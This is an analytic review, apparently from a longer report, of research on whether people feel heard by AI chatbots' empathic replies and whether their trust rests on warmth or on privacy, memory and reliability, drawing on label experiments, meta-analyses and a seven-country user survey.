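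Other AI replies often contain advice. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, broke replies to Reddit posts down into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validation, advice and self-disclosure. Their first study compared 303 replies from three language models with 290 from paid writers who had a background in psychology. Readers rated the models' replies as more empathic. Across the three models, between 89% and 99% of replies contained advice, compared with 89% of the human ones. With newer models and 1,000 posts, the figure fell to 55% for two models and 81% for the third.

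The models' replies were more regular than the human ones. Most began by paraphrasing the post and validating the feeling, perhaps with "I'm so sorry to hear that", before moving on to advice and information. A template for this pattern matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies in the first study and 40% of the human ones. In the second study it matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies but only 6% of highly rated replies by Reddit users. Of those users, 68% mentioned something similar from their own lives, which the models in the first study never did.

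### Replies to verbal harassment

*Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, June 2026) reports the largest effect in support of this view, but also the detail that fits it least well. The study used six real abusive comments from social media, ranging from "You're an idiot" to a message saying the recipient deserved to die. The researchers collected replies from 604 lay people, who imagined that a friend had received the comment, and from 216 mental health professionals, who wrote as if to a patient. Four general-purpose language models answered the same scenarios.

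Then 431 other people imagined receiving one of the comments from a stranger and not knowing how to respond. Each read three replies in random order, one from OpenAI's GPT-4o, one from a lay person and one from a professional. The instructions said only that they had reached out for support and received this response, not who or what had written it. Participants rated how heard they felt using three statements from the scale by Roos and colleagues.

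GPT-4o's replies averaged 5.43 on the seven-point scale, compared with 4.15 for the professionals' replies and 4.39 for the lay people's. The AI's lead remained when the researchers adjusted for word count, and it also held among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment themselves.

The replies carried no label, so these scores measure only the quality of the writing. If readers assumed that a human had written all of them, and if an AI label lowered scores here as much as it did in Yin and colleagues' study, a truthful label would cut the AI's lead by about 0.7 points, from 1.0 to about 0.3 over lay people and from 1.3 to about 0.6 over professionals.

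GPT-4o's largest advantage was in what Bergner and colleagues call action orientation, which covers guidance that helps the person take back control. Participants rated its replies 5.22 on this, compared with 3.61 for the professionals' replies and 3.67 for the lay people's. Across all the replies the researchers collected, language models' replies contained an average of 5.6 coping strategies, while humans' replies contained 1.3. Readers who explained why they preferred the AI's replies often mentioned the practical suggestions alongside the validation and the calm tone.

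The scenario probably explains much of this. These participants had imagined not knowing how to respond, so a reply that only sympathised would have left their question unanswered. The people in the 2024 experiment had described a complicated situation without necessarily asking for a solution. "Hold back advice" therefore looks like the weakest part of the recipe. It may be better to give advice after acknowledgement and match it to what the person wants, as when the chatbot asked the woman whether she would rather talk or get suggestions. The models' template is consistent with acknowledging first, but Gueorguieva and colleagues did not rearrange replies to test whether the order matters.

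### How large the advantage is

Researchers compare results across different rating scales with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores:

*d* = (average for AI − average for humans) ÷ standard deviation

In the harassment study, GPT-4o scored 1.28 points higher than the professionals. The pooled standard deviation was about 1.56, so the effect size was *d* = 0.82. Compared with the lay people, *d* was 0.66.

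A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, gives a lower estimate of AI's usual advantage. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, cite an estimate of *d* = 0.55 for short empathic replies. The figure comes from a 2025 preprint of a review since published as Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), *AI-Generated Empathy*. A companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, describes the analysis behind it. Gueorguieva and colleagues give the later estimate as 0.54, using Hedges' *g*, which corrects *d* for small samples. It combines 19 effect sizes, all of which favoured AI.

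If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of reply, a *d* of 0.55 means that a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time. The human reply would score higher the other 35% of the time. In the harassment study, scores for feeling heard varied more for human replies, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 for either group of humans and 1.28 for GPT-4o. This fits Thornton's explanation that a model gains mainly by avoiding the bad replies people sometimes write.

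The pooled figure mostly concerns how empathic a reply seems, which is close to feeling heard but not the same. A stranger can rate a message as empathic without having shared anything themselves. Shi and colleagues also point out that in most studies in this literature, participants did not know the source and had not chosen it. The estimate is therefore best understood as the advantage of the replies' wording alone.

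### Who the human writers were

The human writers in the 2024 experiment were untrained strangers recruited online, so outperforming them is weak evidence that software can listen as well as a good friend or a therapist. The writers also had no shared history with the person they were answering, which is the main thing a friend can draw on.

Defenders of the view have fairly good evidence that AI replies can be rated above those of trained people. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found an AI advantage over experts, who included trained crisis responders, according to a University of Toronto news article. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) compared licensed therapists' answers to questions on a public message board with answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama.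 Both the 150 ordinary users and the 23 therapists who took part rated the AI answers as clearer and more supportive. The gap also doesn't seem to come from a lack of human effort, because Shi and colleagues report that paying people to write better replies did not narrow it.

These comparisons may not measure what therapists are good at. The professionals in the harassment study had nearly 15 years of experience on average, yet their replies made readers feel no more heard than those of lay people, and readers rated them slightly lower on emotional validation. This probably reflects the task rather than training that does very little for listening. The professionals typed a few sentences about an abusive comment and had no patient to ask what had happened, as a therapist normally would before replying. Bergner and colleagues limit the finding to brief replies to harassment shown without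 its context.

Comparing AI with friends instead of strangers would be a more demanding test. A friend's reply might be clumsier than GPT-4o's and still make the woman feel more heard, because the friend knows her son. None of these experiments included friends, so the evidence shows only that AI replies usually do better than strangers' replies.

### Whether the raters were recipients or onlookers

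Much of the evidence comes from people who were not part of the conversation, although only the person who spoke can say whether she felt heard. In the most common design among the 23 studies that Ong and colleagues reviewed, researchers collect replies to descriptions of people in need of support, then ask a separate group how empathic the replies seem, according to *Teaching*, a column in the APS magazine *Observer*. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026) criticizes claims that AI is better at empathy, partly because they rely on these third-party judges.

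An onlooker can easily tell whether a reply is kind and well organised, but it's harder for her to tell whether it picked up the one thing that mattered to the writer. If the woman cared much more about her son than about her sleep, a reply with excellent advice on insomnia might impress onlookers but not her. Onlooker studies could therefore be biased towards fluent replies that miss the point.

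The 2024 experiment is strongest on this point. Its participants described situations from their own lives and read replies to those descriptions, and they still felt more heard by the AI's words. Shi and colleagues cite several other studies in which recipients also rated AI above humans. The harassment study falls in between, since its participants imagined being the target. Having been harassed in the past made little difference to their ratings, which is reassuring, but even the participants who had been harassed were not reading replies to their own requests for help.

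### One written reply and a conversation

Most of this evidence concerns a single message, so it misses part of what it means to feel heard. Establishing common ground normally takes at least one more turn, in which the speaker can correct the listener. Replies in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study seldom prompted such a turn, as only 1% to 11% of them, depending on the model, asked the poster a question.

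Defenders of this view answer that conversation should suit software even better. A chatbot can take up a correction at once, and its replies are as patient on the twentieth message as on the first. Human listeners also seem to say less in typed conversation. In five-minute live chats run by Shi and colleagues, human listeners wrote about 15 words per turn and AI listeners about 57, although both had the same instructions to be supportive.

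Results from live exchanges are less favourable than this argument suggests. In the live chats, everyone knew whether the listener was a human or an AI, and people rated the AI's support as better only if they had chosen to talk to an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people do a text version of an exercise that builds closeness between strangers. In the emotionally engaging exchanges, people felt closer to the AI than to humans, but only when the AI was labelled as human. Closeness is not the same as feeling heard, but the pattern suggests that good wording also works in live exchanges, though less well once people know an AI wrote it.

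Repetition could also weaken the advantage. A reply that paraphrases, validates and then advises may seem attentive the first time, but a user who has read thirty of them may recognise the formula and feel processed rather than heard. Or she may not mind, just as people don't mind a good doctor asking everyone the same opening questions. The comparisons between AI and human replies have been too short to show which is more likely.

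## The view that people must believe someone understands them

On the relational view, being heard requires a listener who understands what the speaker says, cares about it and puts effort into it. A chatbot's reply is therefore worth less than the same words from a person to a user who thinks that the chatbot is no such listener. Similarly, a condolence letter matters to its recipient partly because somebody wrote it, and she may well think less of it if she later learns that software composed it.

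This is compatible with Roos and colleagues' definition, in which feeling heard depends on what the speaker perceives. A defender of the relational view can agree and add that the speaker has to perceive a listener. It is hard to find attention, empathy or a sense of "we" in a text if you think nobody meant it. The view is therefore about whether users believe someone is there, regardless of whether someone is. If it is right, users should feel heard by a program they mistake for a person, but not by a person they mistake for a program.

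The strict form of this view is that nobody can feel heard by something they believe is mindless. The milder form is that believing someone is listening adds something good wording can't. The psychologist Anat Perry takes roughly the milder position in *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), a news release from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. She says AI can produce replies that seem empathic, but people would rather have a fellow human who "truly understands" and who shares their feelings and concern.

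*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical reply to Perry, objects that the value of empathy does not depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is still valuable when the child doubts it is genuine. That seems right about value, but the child presumably doesn't feel heard, and the relational view is about that feeling. The reply also points out that attitudes change. This is harder to answer, because a penalty that depends on how people now regard AI may not last.

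### What an AI label might take away

One explanation for why an AI label lowers ratings is that an AI cannot share feelings. A chatbot that writes "my heart sank when I read this" is not describing something that happened to it, as a person would be. If so, the label should lower ratings most for replies that express shared feeling, and only slightly for replies that just show understanding.

Another explanation is that an AI gives up nothing to attend to someone, whereas a friend who spends an hour on someone's bad evening gives up that hour. The article from APS connects this with a distinction that the psychologist Molly Crockett and others draw between "thin" and "thick" empathy. Desmond Ong adds there that empathy between people builds a relationship they can call on later. If this explanation is right, even an accurate reply that only expresses understanding should lose value when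 it comes from an AI, because understanding takes a person effort too. A human's message should also lose value if the sender let software write it. And the penalty for AI replies should shrink when readers think a lot of effort went into them.

The third explanation is that a chatbot has no experiences of its own, such as lying awake for a week or shouting at a child. If this explanation is right, the loss should be greatest for troubles that outsiders supposedly can't grasp, such as bereavement, and there should be a smaller loss when the reply comes from a human without the relevant experience. The woman who wrote about her son might then discount a childless stranger's reply as well as a chatbot's.

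### Replies from one model under two labels

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* tests the relational view quite directly in nine studies with a total of 6,282 participants. AI wrote the replies, and the researchers varied who participants believed had written them.

*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) describes and repeats the first experiment. In the original, 725 people each described a recent emotional experience. The researchers told some of them that an AI would reply and the rest that another participant would. Everyone waited 60 seconds and then read a reply written by OpenAI's GPT-4. The model followed the same instructions for every reply, but the wording varied because each reply answered a different story.

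People who believed that a human had replied rated the reply as more empathic (*d* = 0.34). With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen person in the human-label group would give a higher rating than one in the AI-label group about 60% of the time. The gap was somewhat larger (*d* = 0.43) on a score that combined mutual warmth, feeling uplifted, and mutual trust and respect. This score was the experiment's closest measure of emotional trust, but it doesn't measure trust separately.

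Zhao used a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and analysed answers from 272 people. The gaps were similar, at *d* = 0.47 for empathy and 0.37 for the combined score. But people who thought an AI had answered them still rated its empathy above 8 out of 10 on average. This fits poorly with the strict form of the relational view, because belief in a human listener raised scores that were already high without it.

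In later studies, Rubin and colleagues had the model write replies that stressed understanding, shared feeling or concern for the person's welfare. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that stressed understanding scored almost the same whether they were labelled as human or AI, while the other two kinds scored higher when people thought a human had written them. These results fit the first explanation best, provided it covers feeling *for* someone as well as feeling *with* them. They fit the effort explanation less well, unless readers think understanding takes little effort.

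Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate AI reply and a human one that would take longer. Many chose to wait, some for days or weeks. Those who did expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and leave them less lonely. Some even chose to wait just to have a human read their story, without getting any reply, which is very hard to explain if good wording is all that matters.

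*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* found a much weaker label effect. Its participants rated advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by people. In the first experiment, which had a final sample of 641, the label made no reliable difference. Still, the average for each of the four ratings was lowest under the AI label, both for GPT-4's texts and for those written by people. Nearly a third of the original participants had failed to recall what they had been told about the author.

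In the second experiment, with 500 participants, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added a small picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label reliably lowered ratings of overall quality and of emotional empathy, which fell from 3.41 to 3.08 out of 5. Differences in ratings for understanding and motivation to help did not meet the researchers' strict threshold. The label mattered when people noticed it, and again it affected shared feeling more than understanding.

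These participants read advice meant for someone else. If the relational view is right, the lack of a listener should matter most to the person who wants to be heard, so the effect should be smaller among onlookers.

### Ratings before and after people learn the source

Jain, Pareek and Carlbring (2024), in *Revealing the source*, asked 140 people to rate replies to ten personal problems, such as a lack of motivation. ChatGPT had written one reply to each problem and a human the other, but participants believed that human counsellors had written them all. Six months later, 111 of them rated the same replies knowing which were which. These are the average totals out of 50:

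| Rating | ChatGPT, source hidden | ChatGPT, source known | Human, source hidden | Human, source known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 36.3 | 34.9 | 33.7 | 37.7 |
| Professionalism | 36.2 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 35.8 |
| Practicality | 36.7 | 36.2 | 34.0 | 37.1 |

ChatGPT lost its lead when people learned the source of the replies, mostly because ratings of the human replies rose. All three of those gains were statistically reliable, but none of the changes for ChatGPT was.

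This is odd if ratings depend on believing that a person is listening. Participants had always thought that humans wrote the human replies, so they learned nothing new about those in the second round. They did learn that no human had written ChatGPT's replies, yet their ratings of those replies barely fell. Perhaps participants valued human authorship only once they could no longer take it for granted. They may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to favour humans. The researchers could not match individuals across the two rounds, so a change in who took part may also explain some of the shift.

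Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain, two of the same researchers, later ran a more elaborate version, *Perceived Authorship and Conversational Evaluations* (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine*). The 84 participants were postgraduate clinical psychology students in India, all with some internship experience. They read three excerpts from real therapy sessions and three written by a customised ChatGPT, and rated each for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness.

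When no source was given, the students rated the AI's excerpts higher on all three. The researchers then labelled the AI's text as human and the therapists' text as AI, and the excerpts labelled as human scored higher. Finally, they gave the true sources, and the therapists' excerpts scored higher. The texts were the same in the last two rounds, but the ranking reversed with the label. In the 2024 experiment with Bing Chat, by contrast, wording and label mattered about equally.

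The students had a professional stake in the outcome because they were training for the job the AI was imitating. They also rated the same six texts three times, and by the last round they knew the researchers had misled them. Even their ratings of factual correctness changed with the label, which suggests a general preference for humans more than a specific sense that someone had listened.

Some researchers have people guess whether a human or an AI wrote a reply instead of telling them. In research by Hatch and colleagues (reported by Healio, 2025), people could barely tell ChatGPT's replies from therapists', yet responded more positively to those they believed a therapist had written. Licensed clinicians did much the same in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*. Guesses are weaker evidence than labels, because a reader who likes a reply may conclude from its warmth that a human wrote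 it.

### Effort, experience and what the user puts in

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) found in all four of its studies that people saw a lot of effort in AI replies. This counts against the idea that an AI's attention seems worthless because it takes no effort. In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose a human or an AI to respond to each. They chose humans 58% of the time. The researchers then sent them replies to one or two of those situations, correctly labelled as human or AI.

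People felt more heard by the AI's replies than by the human replies, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and thought slightly more effort had gone into them. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 1.09 more points of feeling heard for human replies and 0.72 for AI replies. Readers seem to care about effort but judge it largely from the text, so a long, careful reply looks effortful whoever wrote it.

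Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the question about an AI's effort strange and answered as if the AI were a person. Participants also rated AI replies only for situations where they had asked for one, which probably favoured the AI. Shi and colleagues likewise found AI support better only when people had chosen it. The AI had no robust advantage over high-quality human replies on authenticity or connection to the responder.

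Messages that a person writes with AI help offer a different test of the effort explanation, because the sender still has feelings and a past. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) analysed 990 evaluations and found that disclosing AI involvement generally made writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, most of all in social and personal messages. Readers mentioned reduced effort, as the effort explanation predicts, but they also mentioned a loss of sincerity. Words chosen by software are poor evidence of what the sender felt, so the finding also supports the explanation from shared feeling. Zhao tested whether people rated supposedly human replies lower when they suspected AI help. The ratings leaned in that direction, but there was no reliable effect, and Zhao wonders whether people are coming to accept such help.

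There is less evidence on lived experience. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* measured emotional empathy by agreement with the statement that the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". A reader could disagree because an AI feels nothing or because it has never been through a break-up. To separate these reasons, researchers could show bereaved people the same reply, tell all of them that a human wrote it, and tell only some that the writer had also lost a parent. If that detail raised ratings a lot, lived experience would matter apart from the capacity to feel.

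Part of the label effect may come from people sharing less when they believe they are talking to an AI, rather than from anything the listener lacks. In the closeness exercise by Kleinert and colleagues, people who believed their partner was an AI wrote about 8% less (182 words on average, compared with 198) and felt less close to the partner afterwards (3.72 on a nine-step scale, compared with 4.17). Across all participants, those who wrote more felt closer. The partner's answers were written in advance, so writing less could not have made them worse. A real chatbot may give a blander reply to a user who writes less, because it has less information to respond to, and that reply would seem to confirm the user's low expectations.

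Closeness grew during the exercise by 1.03 steps among people who thought they were talking to an AI, compared with 1.21 among those who thought they were talking to a human. This again favours the milder form of the relational view over the strict one.

### "Just a tool"

Interviews with people who use chatbots for emotional support raise a different problem for the relational view. Vecchione (2025), in *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?*, reports early findings from a project at Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects. Some interviewees recognised the chatbot as "just a tool" and still found it meaningful. Others spoke of "feeling heard", "seen" or "understood". Vecchione presents these as two groups, so the interviews don't quite show the same people saying both things. But whether the chatbot was "real" was not what mattered to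 them, and users who knew it wasn't conscious still treated it as a coach, a sounding board, a guide or even a friend.

A defender of the relational view could answer that these people found something valuable other than being heard. Many described the chatbot less as a social partner than as a space where they could put their emotions. One compared using it to "shining a flashlight" on their emotions, while therapy turned on "all the lights". This seems similar to keeping a diary, except that the chatbot replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment that supports this reading. Disclosing emotions over a 25-minute conversation had psychological benefits whether people believed their partner was a human or an AI, so some of the relief may come from putting the trouble into words.

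However, if a user says that she felt heard and a theorist replies that she can't have been, because she knew nobody was there, then the strict view is true by definition and no experiment could count against it. The view would also no longer be about what the speaker perceives.

The interviews also complicate the explanation that people value attention because it takes effort to give. One person did not want to "burden" loved ones, and another did not want to be "the friend who's always complaining". The effort that makes a friend's attention valuable can also make the recipient feel indebted, so someone ashamed of needing help again may want attention that takes no one any effort.

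Vecchione's interviewees already used chatbots, so probably few of them had tried one, felt unheard and given up. The interviews show that a person can feel heard without believing that anyone is listening, but they can't show how common this is. A survey of 201 adults points the other way. Respondents significantly preferred psychotherapy without AI assistance, whether face to face or by text, according to Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI*.

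### People who know and come back

In most of these experiments, participants read a message or two from a stranger and were told whether a person or an AI had written it. Someone who has used the same chatbot every few nights for a year already knows it is a machine. Her alternative to the chatbot may be no reply at all, whereas the participants' alternative was kind attention from a stranger. The people who mind most about talking to a machine have also presumably stopped using it. The average penalty for an AI label in these experiments therefore likely overstates the penalty among regular users.

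That point concerns who stays, not whether the penalty fades in a given person. Wenger and colleagues cite some evidence that good experiences with AI reduce aversion to it, but they don't settle what effect repeated conversations have. The lack of a listener could also matter more over time, because people expect more of someone they have confided in for months than of a stranger who sent them a note. If the woman's son ends up in hospital, a friend might drive her there, and she may then notice that the chatbot can't.

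Regular users may also know that they are talking to software without thinking about it at the time. Vecchione found that some users who were well informed about privacy were unconcerned, while others who knew little were worried. Users might likewise know that nobody is listening and not mind. Researchers could test whether having the fact in mind matters by reminding regular users, on randomly chosen days, that no person reads their messages. If users felt less heard on those days, the penalty would depend on having the fact in mind. If they felt just as heard, that feeling would probably not depend on imagining a person at the other end.

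## The view that trust comes from privacy, memory and reliability

Someone who confides in a chatbot takes risks that outlast the conversation. The woman who wrote about shouting at her son may wonder the next day who can read her message, whether the chatbot will remember it, and whether it would have told her if her problem was too serious for it to handle. On the service view, people trust a chatbot mostly because it protects what they disclose, remembers it, does what it promised and makes its limits clear, and much less because it is warm.

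This fits the definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. Her message makes her vulnerable because a company stores it, and a kind reply doesn't make it safer. Kindness also won't help much if the chatbot has forgotten a week later that she has children. Defenders of the view can add that nearly every chatbot now writes kindly, so kindness does little to help users judge which one deserves their trust.

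The experiments on wording and labels were unlikely to show that trust comes from privacy, memory and reliability, because most participants had little reason to worry about data leaks and no earlier conversations that could be forgotten. Testing this view requires evidence from people who have used a chatbot for longer.

### A survey in seven countries

Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed an online panel in November 2025 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, Italy, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Of the 4,641 people who gave usable answers, they analysed only the 1,343 who had used an AI chatbot for emotional support, defined in the survey as managing stress, processing emotions or personal reflection. The instructions gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples, so the results mainly concern general-purpose assistants.

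Users rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The final questionnaire has 36 statements in seven groups:

| Score | Number of statements | Example of what users rated |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 4 | Conversations with the chatbot are private |
| Personalisation | 3 | It remembers relevant details from earlier conversations |
| Humanlikeness | 11 | It feels more like a companion than a tool |
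| Perceived bias | 5 | It avoids biased assumptions about the user's gender |
| Benefits | 6 | It suggests steps that could improve wellbeing |
| Trust | 4 | It provides credible information |
| Use | 3 | The user often turns to it for emotional support |

The statements about bias are all favourable to the chatbot, so disagreeing with them presumably counts as perceiving bias.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which estimates the factor behind each score and, at the same time, the strength of the paths, or arrows, between those factors. The researchers decide in advance which factors the arrows connect and which way they point, and the software finds the numbers that best reproduce the correlations among all the answers. In this model, arrows run from privacy, personalisation, humanlikeness and perceived bias to trust and benefits, and from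 trust and benefits to use:

trust = 0.486 × privacy + 0.261 × personalisation + 0.153 × humanlikeness − 0.111 × perceived bias + error

use = 0.476 × benefits + 0.348 × trust + error

If two users find their chatbots equally personalised, humanlike and biased, but one scores a standard deviation higher on privacy, the model predicts that her trust will be about half a standard deviation higher. The standardised path from privacy to trust is nearly twice as large as the path from personalisation and more than three times as large as the path from humanlikeness. At first sight, this fits the service view.

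### What the scores for privacy and warmth contain

The privacy score measures more than privacy. It includes the statements "I trust the chatbot to handle sensitive information safely" and "I feel safe sharing my emotions with the chatbot". The second comes close to the definition of emotional trust. The trust score mostly measures whether users find the chatbot credible and honest. Part of the large path from privacy to trust may therefore reflect a link between emotional and cognitive trust.

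Amat-Lefort and colleagues used the heterotrait–monotrait ratio to test how much their scores overlapped. This ratio divides the average correlation between statements from two different scores by the typical correlation between statements within the same score. A ratio of 1 would mean that statements about privacy correlate with statements about trust as strongly as statements within the same score correlate with each other. Privacy and trust had a ratio of 0.82, the highest of any pair and just below the researchers' limit of 0.85. They conclude that the two are distinct but overlap.

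The two factors fail a different test, which requires each factor to explain more of the variation in its own statements than it shares with the other factor. The ratio of 0.82 also estimates the correlation between the factors, which means that they share about 67% of their variation. The trust factor explains only about 61% of the variation in its own four statements. The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale failed the same test. Privacy may still be the most important source of trust, but 0.486 is probably too high an estimate of its separate contribution.

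Warmth is also hard to isolate in this survey. Amat-Lefort and colleagues planned separate scores for understanding the user's feelings, sharing those feelings, and seeming like a person. In the factor analysis, the statements about all three loaded on one factor, so the researchers combined them into a single measure called humanlikeness. They suggest that users form a single impression of whether a chatbot feels human.

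That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that empathy and humanlikeness always go together. Each person rated the chatbot they used, so a halo effect could produce the same result. When Rubin and colleagues changed the label on a reply, the change affected understanding and shared feeling differently. The survey can't show how much users would trust a chatbot that was warm but didn't try to seem human, so the small path from humanlikeness to trust is weak evidence that warmth matters little.

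The survey also provides little evidence on whether being clear about a chatbot's limits builds trust. Amat-Lefort and colleagues wrote one statement about whether the chatbot explains its limitations and another about whether it tells users when to seek professional help, but they dropped both because neither fitted the privacy factor well enough. They kept a similar statement in the trust score, but that statement is part of the measure of trust, so it can't explain trust.

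### From trust to use

Humanlikeness matters more for use than for trust. The model has a second set of paths, which lead to benefits: 0.312 from personalisation, 0.263 from humanlikeness, 0.138 from privacy and −0.297 from perceived bias. Multiplying the numbers along each route gives the total link between a quality and use:

privacy: 0.486 × 0.348 + 0.138 × 0.476 = 0.235

humanlikeness: 0.153 × 0.348 + 0.263 × 0.476 = 0.178

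Humanlikeness is less than a third as strongly linked with trust as privacy is, but about three-quarters as strongly linked with use. A user may return to a warm chatbot because they find it more helpful, without finding it much more trustworthy. Personalisation's total link with use is 0.239, about the same as privacy's.

Even these totals may be too low, because in the model the four qualities affect use only through trust and benefits. The model's paths imply a correlation of about 0.63 between humanlikeness and use, but the heterotrait–monotrait ratio puts it at 0.75, higher than for trust and use (0.68) or benefits and use (0.72). Privacy shows a similar gap. People may use a humanlike chatbot partly because they enjoy its company, which is neither trust nor a benefit listed in the survey.

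The survey can't confirm the direction of any effect in the model, because everyone answered only once and we don't know which of a user's beliefs came first. Someone who already trusts a chatbot may assume that their messages are safe without looking at the settings. Someone who writes to it every day gives it more to remember, so frequent use could produce personalisation. A model with some of the effects reversed might fit the answers equally well. An experiment could give users the same chatbot, tell only some of them that it deletes their messages each night, and compare how much they disclose.

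The analysis also leaves out the 3,298 people who had not used a chatbot for emotional support. If some of them stay away because they worry about their data, a survey of users will underestimate how much privacy affects whether people start using one.

### Which users need trust

Amat-Lefort and colleagues ran the model separately for different groups. Some of the group estimates are above 1, so they appear to be in the scale's raw units and are not comparable with the standardised figures above. In the same raw units, the whole-sample path from trust to use is 0.428, and the path from benefits to use is 0.766.

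| Group | Path from trust to use | Path from benefits to use |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 0.416 | 0.738 |
| Aged 35–44 | 0.708 | 0.351 |
| Aged 45 and over | 0.165 (not significant) | 1.179 |
| No college degree | 0.077 (not significant) | 1.219 |
| Undergraduate degree | 0.556 | 0.531 |
| Postgraduate or professional degree | 0.511 | 0.698 |

The researchers conclude that older users and those without degrees use chatbots for their practical value rather than because they trust them. If so, this limits the service view, because these people might keep using a chatbot they no longer trusted. However, the "older" group starts at 45, and only 71 people in the whole sample were 65 or over.

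Another reason for caution is that trust and benefits are closely related, with a ratio of 0.80, so their effects on use are hard to separate. A small change in the data can raise one path and lower the other. The table is consistent with this, since the groups with almost no path from trust have the largest paths from benefits. The benefits score also includes being able to express feelings without fear of judgement. An older user who returns because she feels safe from judgement would therefore be counted as motivated by benefits, though many people would call that trust.

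The findings on socioeconomic status are more tentative. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step ladder of social standing. Among the 190 people on the bottom four steps, the path coefficient from trust to use was 0.145 and not significant, compared with 0.364 in the middle group and 0.482 in the top group. But the overall test for differences by status was not significant (*p* = .080), and this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper's abstract presents it as a firm finding and refers to "higher-income users", although the survey measured perceived standing, not income.

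Privacy was more closely linked to trust among people of low status (0.611) than among those in the middle (0.388), and this difference did survive the correction. The link was also stronger for people aged 45 and over, people without degrees, and women (0.516, compared with 0.368 for men). Some of the people whose trust depends most on privacy may therefore be the least likely to stop using a chatbot they don't trust, and they may also have fewer other places to go for help.

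Differences between countries are harder to explain. Humanlikeness was clearly linked to trust in the UK and the US (path coefficient 0.303), but barely in Spain and Italy (0.044). Personalisation mattered most in France, Germany and the Netherlands, and perceived bias lowered trust only in Spain and Italy. Privacy was most strongly linked to trust in the UK and the US. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that people without a law like the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, have to judge privacy for themselves. However, half of that group lives in the UK, which has kept most of the GDPR's rules in its own law.

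All seven countries are Western. *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which 394 Americans and 401 Chinese people read invented conversations between ChatGPT and someone asking about mental health. Americans gave higher ratings to longer exchanges, in which ChatGPT built on what the person had already said. Although emojis are an easy way to show warmth, Americans thought less of the information when the replies contained them. When the person had shared painful feelings, emojis also made Americans less willing to use the service themselves. Chinese participants rated every version highly, often at the top of the scale, so the experiment may have missed differences that mattered to them.

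### How trust grows with use

Volpato and colleagues studied 24 people who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support at least once a week. Over two weeks, the participants wrote 92 diary entries and shared 75 chat transcripts, and each then gave an interview. Most were young and lived in British cities, and none was taking medication for their mental health.

Half of them recalled how they had felt at first. Some had seen no point in telling a robot about their feelings, while others thought AI was here to stay and they had better learn to use it. Nine people had moved gradually from practical tasks to emotional support, one of them "accidentally". Eleven came to trust the assistant by checking what it told them, for example against a doctor's advice. Eleven also said it had later become a habit and something like a companion.

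On this account, reliability comes before closeness, as expected under the service view. But the participants described this order from memory, after they had become regular users. People who checked an assistant's answers, found mistakes and stopped using it would not have qualified for the study. Warmth was also present, since 22 of the 24 participants reported feeling better during or after their conversations.

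Almost all of them (22) had also formed an idea of what the assistant was. They said that it felt like talking to a friend, but also described it as a machine that processes information and has no feelings or past. They relied on this idea of its limits to decide what to discuss and how much to believe, though the idea seems to have come largely from their own experience with the assistant. It was not always right, as some believed the assistant was objective because it wasn't human.

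Volpato and colleagues warn that familiarity can feel like trust. An assistant may pick up a user's slang, call him "mate" and refer to things he said last month. The user may then feel at ease with it without having considered what could go wrong. In Luhmann's terms, this is confidence, which falls short of trust.

### Control over the conversation

Learning to control the assistant was one of the most common steps towards trust. Seventeen participants described correcting its replies, giving it more background or rewriting their instructions. One wrote in her diary that she felt unseen by its responses and doubted the prompt she was using. By the next entry she had changed the prompt and felt "more seen".

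This may not be trust in the assistant, since a user who controls the conversation is less vulnerable and needs less trust. Several participants said they were somewhat sceptical of the replies and relied on their own judgement. They may have trusted themselves to handle the assistant, which would make them willing to use it even if they thought it unreliable.

*The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough test by comparing two purpose-built tools with opposite approaches to user control. In random order, 26 university students in New Zealand used Woebot for two weeks and Wysa for another two. Both tools were largely scripted at the time, but Woebot chose the topics and usually offered a set of replies, while Wysa let users type freely and decide what to talk about. The students took screenshots of moments that affected them and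 discussed them in weekly interviews.

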